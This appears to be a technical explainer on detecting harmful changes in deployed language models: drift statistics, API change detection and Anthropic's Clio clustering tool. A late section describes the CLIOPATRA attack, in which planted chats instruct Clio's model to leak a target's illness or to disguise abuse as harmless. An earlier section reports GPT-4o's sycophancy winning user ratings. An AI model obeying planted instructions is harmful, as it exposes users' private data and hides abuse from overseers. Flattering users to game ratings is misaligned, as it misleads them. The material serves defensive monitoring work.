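A long quiet period can also slow detection. If the network in the example kept making bets of the same size while nothing changed, wealth would typically shrink by about 2% per prompt. After 200 prompts it would be about 0.017, and a change that began then would take around 350 prompts to detect instead of 150. Restarting the test resets the wealth to 1 but adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which balances false alarms against delay in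 detecting a change that begins at an unknown time.

Some harms are too subtle for an automatic score and need human labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) adapts betting to this case. A cheap model predicts the label m(X) for a prompt X, and people supply the true label Y for only some prompts. Each label gives the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m(X)) / r(X)

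where μ is the average prediction and r(X) is the chance of choosing that prompt for labelling, relative to choosing uniformly at random. The division corrects for uneven sampling, as the weights in an audit sample do. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet and δ is the threshold that the operator is testing against. The test again declares a result at 1/α. If the predictions are accurate, the corrections are small and reviewers can label fewer prompts.

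### When the provider may not announce a change

Many operators rent their language model from another company through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can change the model without telling them, and sometimes doesn't know that something has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

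An operator in this position can look for any change, which is much cheaper than scoring answers for harm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests in each of two periods. It then checks whether the averages differ more than they would if the answers were randomly shuffled between the periods. On small open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

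The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes were to models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The providers did not confirm the changes. Two of those contacted said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

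Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, but the 2026 method needs only text. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model gives each token about half the time. Even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

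Chauvin and colleagues collected 50 reference answers for each such prompt and then three new answers a day. If nothing has changed, the three answers to one prompt all agree a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is about 0.1%. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one, in which requests for a Mistral model went to an entirely different model. The method requires suitable prompts, which they found on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

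A less specialised approach compares ordinary features of text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of short texts. They compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects differences between two distributions. Testing many features, like testing every week, raises the chance of a false alarm, so they divided the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

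For models with open weights, an operator can run its own copy as a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the API and many from the local copy, and scores each answer by how likely the local copy is to produce its words. It then ranks the API's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly.

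An honest provider's answers can also fail such a test, because providers choose how random the answers are and add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together. It then counts individual answers that remain very unlikely under the advertised model, since these may come from a cheaper substitute. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of detecting a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests. Once calibrated to accept the same honest variation, Zhu and colleagues' test never detected the main substitutes at that rate.

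The new test also misses some substitutions. In one setting, it never detected an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests. An older version is one of the more plausible substitutes because it is likely to write in a similar way.

None of these methods can show why the answers changed. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that text alone can't show which part of the service changed or whether the provider intended it. A dishonest provider could also recognise a published probe set and send those prompts to the genuine model. Above all, a detected change need not be harmful. An operator can run a lightweight test daily, and run the full probe set with harm scores only when that test detects a change.

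### When the users have changed

If the live harmful rate rises while the probe results stay steady, the most likely explanation is a change in what users ask. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, ACL, 2026) studied how much such changes matter, using English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024.

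They built 192 settings in which the training prompts came from an earlier period, a different group of users or a different place than the test prompts. For these settings they trained 81 models, starting from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each setting, they compared the trained model with an "oracle", a copy trained on data from the same period, group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, choosing the better answer to each.

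The models trained on the "wrong" data lost an average of 73% of these comparisons. A model can lose with a good answer if the oracle's is slightly better, so this doesn't mean that 73% of answers were bad or that performance fell by 73%. The figure measures how well the models followed instructions and doesn't cover harmful responses.

The average also combines very different results. Models trained on another user group's prompts lost 87% of comparisons, and those trained on another place's prompts lost 88%. Models trained on earlier months' prompts lost 44%, won 37% and tied most of the rest, so the oracle's advantage was small. One reason may be that the oracle's training data covered the whole period up to the test month, including the earlier months that the other model had learned from. For an operator, a new group of customers may matter more than the passage of a few months.

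How different prompts look is also a poor guide to how much performance drops. By one automatic measure of text similarity, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months, but the loss rate was twice as high across user groups. Distance measures on live traffic may mislead in the same way.

### The behaviour nobody scored

A replay can reveal a change in the model only if someone scores the behaviour that changed. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI tested maths, coding, chat and personality with fixed sets of prompts, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. None of these tests scored sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet incorporated its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, into its deployment process.

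The test with real users tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The update had also added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people like being flattered, a flattering model does well on both the test and the training signal. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

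OpenAI's deployment tests did not include a score for sycophancy until after the rollback. Without one, a better statistical test would not have helped. A betting test on toxicity could correctly have found no change, because flattery can be harmful without containing a toxic word. A test for any change would have raised an alarm, but OpenAI already knew that it had changed the model. Operators that save the probe answers from every version can at least rescore them when someone identifies a new problem, and find out when it began.

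OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports another instance of this gap, in which limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new failures that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

Reading replayed answers without a fixed list of faults can narrow the gap. In a retrospective analysis, OpenAI found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This was the only new kind of misalignment the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the result is only weak evidence of how often such an audit would miss a new kind.

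## Setting alarms on live traffic

A probe set contains only prompts that the operator chose, so it can't show what new users are asking or how the model answers them. To find out, operators monitor live traffic. Every day or week, a program compares recent conversations with a reference window, a past period or dataset that represents normal traffic. If the difference passes a threshold, the program raises an alarm and somebody investigates.

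### Choosing the reference window

A fixed reference, such as the moderation model's training data or the traffic from the month of its release, stays the same. A rolling reference moves forward over time to cover, say, the previous ten weeks.

A rolling reference can hide slow change because it moves with the traffic. Suppose companionship chats grow steadily from 5% to 15% of traffic over 20 weeks, or half a percentage point a week. Their share triples, but it is never more than 2.75 points above the average of the previous ten weeks. Real traffic can change this slowly. According to *Microsoft study shows people use AI very differently at different times*, conversations with Microsoft's Copilot drifted from work and technology towards social and personal matters during 2025.

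For *popmon*, ING Bank's monitoring package, Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022) recommend a fixed reference when monitoring a trained classifier, because the classifier's performance depends on how closely new data resemble its training data. But a fixed reference goes out of date. Once traffic has moved far enough from it, the alarm stays on permanently, and a new change is hard to distinguish from the old one. Operators can run a rolling reference alongside the fixed one, using the fixed reference to measure how far traffic has moved and the rolling one to detect when it moved.

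An alarm that compares live traffic with a reference sample works poorly if the reference already contains the harm. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector for model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries to train a copy of it. With a clean reference, the detector caught 59.7% of the traffic windows in which 5% of queries came from an extraction attempt, and it raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary windows. When extraction queries also made up 5% of the reference, it caught only 0.3% of those windows, and false alarms rose to 62.7% because ordinary traffic now differed from the reference.

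### Three measures of difference

The **population stability index** (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) lists it among the standard tools for monitoring language models. If category j has a share qⱼ of the reference and pⱼ of current traffic, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

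Here is the calculation for five topics, with invented shares:

| Topic | Reference | Current | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 30% | 26% | 0.006 |
| Homework | 25% | 22% | 0.004 |
| Writing | 25% | 22% | 0.004 |
| Companionship | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Other | 15% | 15% | 0.000 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.123 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb: a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. By either standard, the change in the table is small, although the same growth in companionship nearly doubled the rate of harmful responses in the earlier example.

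These cut-offs don't account for sample size. With k categories and m conversations, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m, which is 0.18 for ten categories and 50 conversations. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed, with a cut-off of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. The PSI also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two periods, which happens whenever a new topic appears.

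The **Jensen–Shannon distance** avoids this problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

JS = √( ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ / mⱼ) )

An empty category adds zero to its own sum. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. For the table, it is 0.146.

Both measures need categories, which raw text lacks. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) grouped the reference texts into clusters by these numbers, assigned each new text to the nearest cluster, and compared each cluster's share of the reference texts with its share of the new ones. Dividing the numbers into ranges would be impractical, since even two ranges for each of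 256 numbers would create 2²⁵⁶ categories. More clusters made the measure more sensitive, but the benefit levelled off at between six and ten. With so few clusters, the method assigns a new kind of conversation to the nearest existing cluster.

A **two-sample test on embeddings** needs no categories. Liu and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of texts within each period with their similarity across periods:

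MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of two different texts from the reference, and y and y′ are the embeddings of two different texts from current traffic. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls. If the two periods have the same distribution, texts are on average as similar across periods as within them, and the result is close to zero.

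Liu and colleagues compared windows of 1,500 queries with batches of ordinary queries. They set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of comparisons between ordinary batches exceeded. Across 14 pairings of extraction and ordinary queries, the test caught every window in which extraction made up 25% of queries, 93.7% of windows when the share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. In a separate check of window size on five of the pairings, the test caught 74.4% of windows at a 5% share with 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% with 100.

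### Why whole-traffic measures miss new harms

Detection falls with the attacker's share because ordinary traffic dilutes the difference. The easiest measure for showing this is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

In the table it is 10%, the share of traffic that would have to change topic to turn one column into the other.

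Now suppose that a new pattern, with distribution N, makes up a share e of traffic and that everything else stays as it was in the reference, Q. Current traffic is then (1 − e)Q + eN. It differs from Q by e(N − Q), so

TV(current, Q) = e · TV(N, Q) ≤ e

A harm in 0.1% of conversations can therefore move the distance by at most 0.001. With 10,000 conversations spread over the five topics in the table, chance alone moves it by an average of about 0.0076. The operator would need about 570,000 conversations to reduce that average to 0.001, and even then an ordinary change in what people talk about could easily move the distance more than the harm does.

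The other measures have the same problem. A new pattern that shared no category with earlier traffic would need to reach about 17% of conversations before the Jensen–Shannon distance passed 0.30, the threshold that Xin and colleagues used in DriftGuard. MMD² shrinks with the square of the pattern's share, e, while its chance variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the window size. Finding a 0.1% pattern as reliably as a 10% one would take a window about 10,000 times as large, or 15 million queries instead of 1,500.

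### Monitoring slices and scores

An operator can reduce the dilution by monitoring slices of traffic, such as one language, one product or one kind of customer. If a harm appears in 0.1% of all conversations, and all of those conversations fall within a slice that makes up 2% of traffic, it affects 5% of that slice. However, the operator has to choose the slices before knowing where the harm will appear, and each additional slice can raise more false alarms.

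The moderation model's raw scores provide another way to narrow the search. Suppose 1% of conversations normally get middling scores, and a new harm gives another 0.1% middling scores too. Among 100,000 conversations, the number with middling scores rises from about 1,000 to 1,100. Chance typically moves this count by only about 31, so a rise of 100 stands out. But the count doesn't rise if the model confidently scores the new harm as safe.

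Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested score monitors on pairs of prompts and responses screened by Llama Guard 3, an openly available moderation model. Each simulated stream began with ordinary traffic, then added material from one harm category, whose share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 pairs. They simulated 100 streams, using ten random seeds for each of ten categories.

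One monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores with those from the quiet period. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, D = max |F(s) − G(s)|, where F(s) and G(s) are the shares of conversations that score at most s in each period. The monitor detected the new category in all 100 streams, but the category's median share of traffic at the first alarm was 13.4%. By then, around 570 pairs from the new category would have arrived.

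Sandoval and Topcu's own monitor uses Llama Guard's internal state to estimate whether each verdict is correct, and raises an alarm if doubtful verdicts become more common. It also caught all 100, at a median share of 11.5%. Both figures are more than a hundred times the 0.1% in the example above. The categories were new to the monitor, but Llama Guard may already have learned them, so a harm it had never learned might be harder to detect.

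The researchers also tried introducing categories one at a time, adding each to the reference after dealing with its alarm. Two of these five runs ended when a new category raised no alarm. By then, earlier harms made up 43% of the reference in one run and 54% in the other.

### DriftGuard's monitors

DriftGuard, which Xin and colleagues published in June 2026, combines whole-traffic measures with monitors for particular harms and for the classifier's behaviour. It has five families of monitors, each comparing a new batch with a reference batch:

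- **global drift**: the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences
- **identity harm**: the change in the share of comments that attack people's identity, and in the average score for such attacks
- **uncertainty**: the change in the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic (entropy is highest when p is 0.5)
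- **toxic risk**: the change in the average of p, and in the share of comments that the classifier labels toxic
- **false-negative risk**: the change in the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier misses

DriftGuard triggers an update of the classifier if any monitor exceeds its own threshold. Xin and colleagues chose this rule over a combined score because the monitors detect different kinds of failure. They tested it on the later comments in Civil Comments and on DynaHate, the hate-speech dataset collected to be hard for classifiers. Bold figures mark the monitors that fired:

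| Monitor | Needs human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global drift | No | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.0325** | not available |
| Identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | **+0.0313** | not available |
| Entropy | No | 0.03 | +0.0065 | **+0.2188** |
| Average toxic probability | No | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **+0.1409** |
| Share labelled toxic | No | not given | −0.0011 | **+0.1653** |
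| Missed toxic comments | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.0123** | **+0.1311** |

On Civil Comments, only monitors that needed human labels fired, so an operator without fresh labels would have received no alarm. The classifier was missing more toxic comments, but its confidence scores had barely fallen. On DynaHate, where the text was much less like the training data, all three label-free monitors of the classifier's predictions fired. These monitors may therefore be useful for detecting large shifts, but they can't replace an audit sample for smaller ones.

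Label-free monitors cannot detect every kind of drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with lending data that changed the true labels but not the applicants' details. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same, because such measures depend only on the inputs and the model's predictions. In moderation, concept drift that leaves the conversations unchanged likewise cannot be detected without new labels.

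DriftGuard's results are also hard to transfer to a chatbot. Both datasets contain comments written by people rather than by a language model. The reported error rates imply that about half of the test comments were toxic, so the experiments don't test dilution. If only 0.5% of comments were toxic, the missed-toxic monitor couldn't exceed its threshold of 0.005 even if the classifier missed every one of them. Xin and colleagues don't report how often the monitors fire when nothing has changed, which matters a lot because the system acts on any single alarm.

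### Setting an alarm budget

Tracking five measures on each of 40 slices takes 200 monitors. If each runs daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

An operator can set alarm thresholds based on the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. Suppose it runs 200 monitors, each tested once a day, and its staff can investigate one false alarm a week. The monitors run 1,400 tests a week, so each test can have a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%. This stricter threshold makes the monitors less sensitive. If a monitor's daily values follow a normal distribution, a value has to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average to raise an alarm, compared with 1.6 at a 5% false-alarm chance.

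Real values often stray further from the average than a normal distribution predicts. By default, Brugman and colleagues give a yellow warning when a value is more than four standard deviations from the reference average and a red one when it is more than seven. If values were normally distributed, 200 monitors checked once a day would produce a false yellow warning about once every 11 weeks. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/16 of values lie four or more standard deviations away, so there could be up to 12.5 false warnings a day on average.

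For small changes that last, it helps to accumulate evidence over several days. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this with a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which today's value exceeds the average. On a normal day, the subtraction pulls the total back towards zero. If the value settles one standard deviation above its old average, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and passes a threshold of 5 after about ten days. Testing each day separately, with the same false-alarm rate of about one in 940 days, would take around 50 days on average to detect the same shift. The betting tests described earlier have a stricter guarantee that holds however long the monitoring continues.

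### Learning thresholds from quiet periods

The standard deviations should come from the operator's own traffic. Statistical formulas usually account only for sampling error, which almost disappears in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender's customer base that shifts from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would care about the difference. On a chatbot with millions of conversations, such a test would find a statistically significant change nearly every day.

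To measure how much traffic normally varies, an operator can take these steps:

1. Choose past weeks in which audits and user reports revealed no new problem.
2. Run every monitor on each of those days, with the same reference rule and sample size as in live use.
3. Calculate each monitor's average and standard deviation, and set thresholds that fit the alarm budget.
4. Count the false alarms on other quiet weeks that played no part in setting the thresholds.

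Ninety quiet days are too few to estimate the level that one monitor exceeds once in 1,400 tests. But if the operator converts the readings from all 200 monitors to standard deviations and pools them, it has 18,000 values, about 13 of which should lie above that level. This works only if the monitors' extreme values are distributed similarly.

The final check on new weeks can reveal large errors. Sandoval and Topcu set thresholds for three monitors by repeatedly resampling quiet traffic, aiming for false alarms in at most 30% of streams. On 90 quiet streams, the score comparison raised no false alarms and their own monitor raised 14. The third monitor, which tracked the share of low-confidence verdicts, raised an alarm on all 90 because that share was 6.1% in the calibration traffic and 7.3% in the test traffic, a harmless difference. The 90 streams were variations on a single stream, so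 even the two better results may not hold for other traffic.

### Seasons, news and launches

Alarm thresholds set on traffic from a quiet November may fail in February. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 and found that use depended strongly on context and device. Microsoft's announcement of the report mentions a marked rise in conversations about relationships in February, around Valentine's Day. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), students' questions to a course chatbot typically peaked before exams and fell during the autumn break.

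An operator can allow for regular patterns by comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays, and exam weeks with last year's exam weeks. A service in its first year has no previous year to compare with, so it must expect more false alarms. Raising the thresholds during busy periods is risky because the alarms could miss a new harm that appears at the same time.

News and product launches don't repeat on a schedule, so the operator needs a log of them to check against the alarms. A launch can change who uses the service as well as what they do with it. Health was the most common topic on phones in every month that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied. A new mobile app would therefore probably set off an alarm on health conversations, even if no existing user changed their habits.

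Separating new accounts from old ones helps show whether a shift in traffic comes from new users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared Bing Copilot users who had started at different times and found that trends in the whole population came from differences between these groups, not from changes in individual users. If a topic grows only among accounts opened since a launch, the launch is a likely cause. The new conversations could still be harmful, and a moderation model trained on the old users' conversations may have had no similar examples in its training data.

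## Finding unnamed harms by clustering and novelty scores

An alarm on live traffic shows that something has changed, but not what the new conversations contain. Counting conversations in known categories doesn't help if the harm isn't in the taxonomy. An operator can search without a list of harms by grouping similar conversations and looking through the groups. It can also measure how far each conversation is from everything in the moderation model's training data.

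### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for grouping conversations with Claude. Staff can use it to see patterns across millions of conversations without reading them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights, but most of the research uses the original name. Clio works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user was asking for. Each answer is a "facet". Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
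2. An embedding model converts each summary of a user's request into 768 numbers.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the requests into k clusters. It looks for k centres that make the total squared distance Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖² small, where zᵢ is the embedding of request i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
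5. The same model groups the clusters under broader headings, so that staff can start from a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands of specific ones.

Clio also has four layers of privacy protection. In two of them, Clio prompts the models in steps 1 and 4 to leave out private information. Clio also drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and uses another model to remove any cluster whose description could identify a person or small group.

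Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about $490, far less than paying people to read them.

### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known subjects. Clio formed its own clusters and matched each one to a subject from the list. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of chats covering 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the drop came partly from Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial chats worse, and partly from overlap between the subjects.

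Finding an unnamed harm is harder than this test, because Clio had a list of the correct subjects and each subject made up about 5% of the chats on average. In a more informative run without the list, most of the groups were sensible, but a significant share of the geopolitics questions ended up in a group named "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which Sangfor's guardrail missed, could easily go unnoticed in a group with a name like that.

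Harmful requests can also be lost when conversations are summarised before clustering. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries to be accurate, and the main problem was that some summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, but this depends on the model detecting the harm.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes other problems, which appeared in a pilot where three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote their own questions for the model to answer, and a badly worded question could produce misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. In one study, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

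Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that cluster descriptions tend to overstate harm. The naming prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find fault when asked to look for it. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. If asked what went wrong in a conversation without the option to answer "nothing", it will name a problem every time.

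Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of prevalence, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. So a cluster that appears in June but not in May might contain nothing new. An operator can check by assigning May's conversations to June's clusters and comparing the counts. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories, and uses the clusters to learn what each category contains.

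### What Anthropic found with Clio

A spam network is the best example of what clustering adds. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded the accounts were working together and removed them. A moderation model that judges one conversation at a time could not have found this network, no matter how good its training data was.

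Other clusters led Anthropic to accounts reselling access to Claude, and to a group of accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. The wording in some of this activity varied enough that a search for matching text would have missed it, but Clio grouped it by meaning.

Anthropic also used Clio when it thought surprises were likely. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff clustered conversations in which Claude did so. Before that year's US elections, a model selected conversations related to politics or voting, and Clio grouped them for the safety team to review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

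These published examples show that Clio can find known harms in patterns that other tools miss. But Anthropic's usage policy already banned everything in them, so they are not evidence that Clio has found a category of harm that nobody had named. Staff may have learned about new harms in runs that Anthropic did not describe.

Clustering can also reveal where a moderation model makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from late 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed showed where the classifiers had likely made errors.

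The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with CVs, questions about network security, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged too few translations of sexually explicit text and only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Claude's ratings agreed fairly well with people's on a separate set of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the comparison can only reveal a harm if Claude rates it as harmful. If Claude rates a new harm as acceptable and the classifiers rarely flag it, the cluster's low rating matches its few flags, and someone would have to notice the problem from the cluster's name.

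### Small clusters and rare harms

Dropping small clusters protects users because a description based on three people's conversations could reveal something about one of them. It also hides rare harms. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. Even if all 25 formed their own cluster, Clio would drop it.

To have a 95% chance of at least 50 cases, the sample would need about 620,000 conversations. Analysing that many would cost only about $300 at 2024 prices, so a large operator can partly make up for the minimum with a larger sample. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" for future outside studies, and a minimum of 500, for example, would require about 5.4 million conversations for the same harm. A larger sample also doesn't help if all the cases come from one person, because Clio requires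 a minimum number of accounts too.

Removing small clusters protects users' privacy but can hide rare harms, so Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety work. These runs have no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic relies on access controls to protect users instead. Outside researchers receive only results with small clusters removed, so they are less likely to find a rare harm that Anthropic has overlooked.

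Removing the minimum doesn't solve the whole problem, because k-means can still put a rare harm in a larger cluster. Clusters average 100 conversations, so even if all 25 cases landed in one cluster of that size, they would make up only a quarter of it. The prompt instructs the model to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so the other 75 conversations could determine the name. If the 25 cases were spread over many clusters, the names would be even less likely to mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

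Using more clusters makes each one smaller but gives staff more of them to review. Anthropic doesn't publish how many it uses, because abusers could work out from that number how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

An operator could also select a promising part of the traffic first, as Anthropic did before the elections. If 2% of conversations concern elections and the harm occurs only there, the operator could screen 12.5 million conversations to collect 250,000 on the subject. These would contain 1,250 cases instead of 25. But someone has to choose the subject before knowing what the harm is, and a model has to screen all 12.5 million conversations.

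### An attack on Clio's privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. An automated checker flagged about 10% of the original conversations as containing private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The test did not include attempts to defeat the protections.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could make a cluster description reveal a target's illness. They planted chats that resembled the target's, so that a cluster could reach the minimum size while containing only one real person's conversation. The planted chats also carried instructions to include the illness in the description.

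Researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical chats as targets among 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in each target chat. When Clio ran on Claude models, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17 of the 100 targets, all correctly. With Qwen models, it named a disease for 65 and got one wrong.

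The attack was much less effective when Clio analysed more chats. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of targets with 1,000 chats and from 2% with 100,000. In one set of tests, Clio's automated privacy checker approved all 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted a disease, although a similar checker had been 98% accurate on Anthropic's own test examples.

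Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It does not publish the period a study covers until afterwards, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks examining the pilot's data and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test planted chats, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to attempt the attack.

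Sampling makes it much harder to target a particular person. If a study includes 1% of conversations, an attacker would need to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 1% chance of being included. Sampling gives less protection in a safety run that covers most of the traffic, but the attacker would then also need access to the restricted results.

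The attack also shows that users can influence how Clio describes their conversations. In one version, the planted instructions produced descriptions that looked like harmless requests for help with a research paper. Someone might be able to hide abuse in a similar way, so safety staff should read some of the conversations even in clusters that look harmless.

### Formal privacy guarantees

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system similar to Clio but with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set S of possible outputs from the system M,

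P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ allows a tiny chance that the privacy guarantee fails. Urania uses a private clustering method, adds random noise to its keyword counts, and describes each cluster using common keywords instead of conversation summaries.

The guarantee also makes rare harms hard to find. If a harm appears in m conversations, removing all of them changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(mε), ignoring δ. With ε = 0.1 and ten harmful conversations, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If the system reports this harm by mistake in 1% of runs when it is absent, it can report it in at most about 2.7% of runs when it is present. Better clustering cannot raise that limit under the same privacy guarantee.

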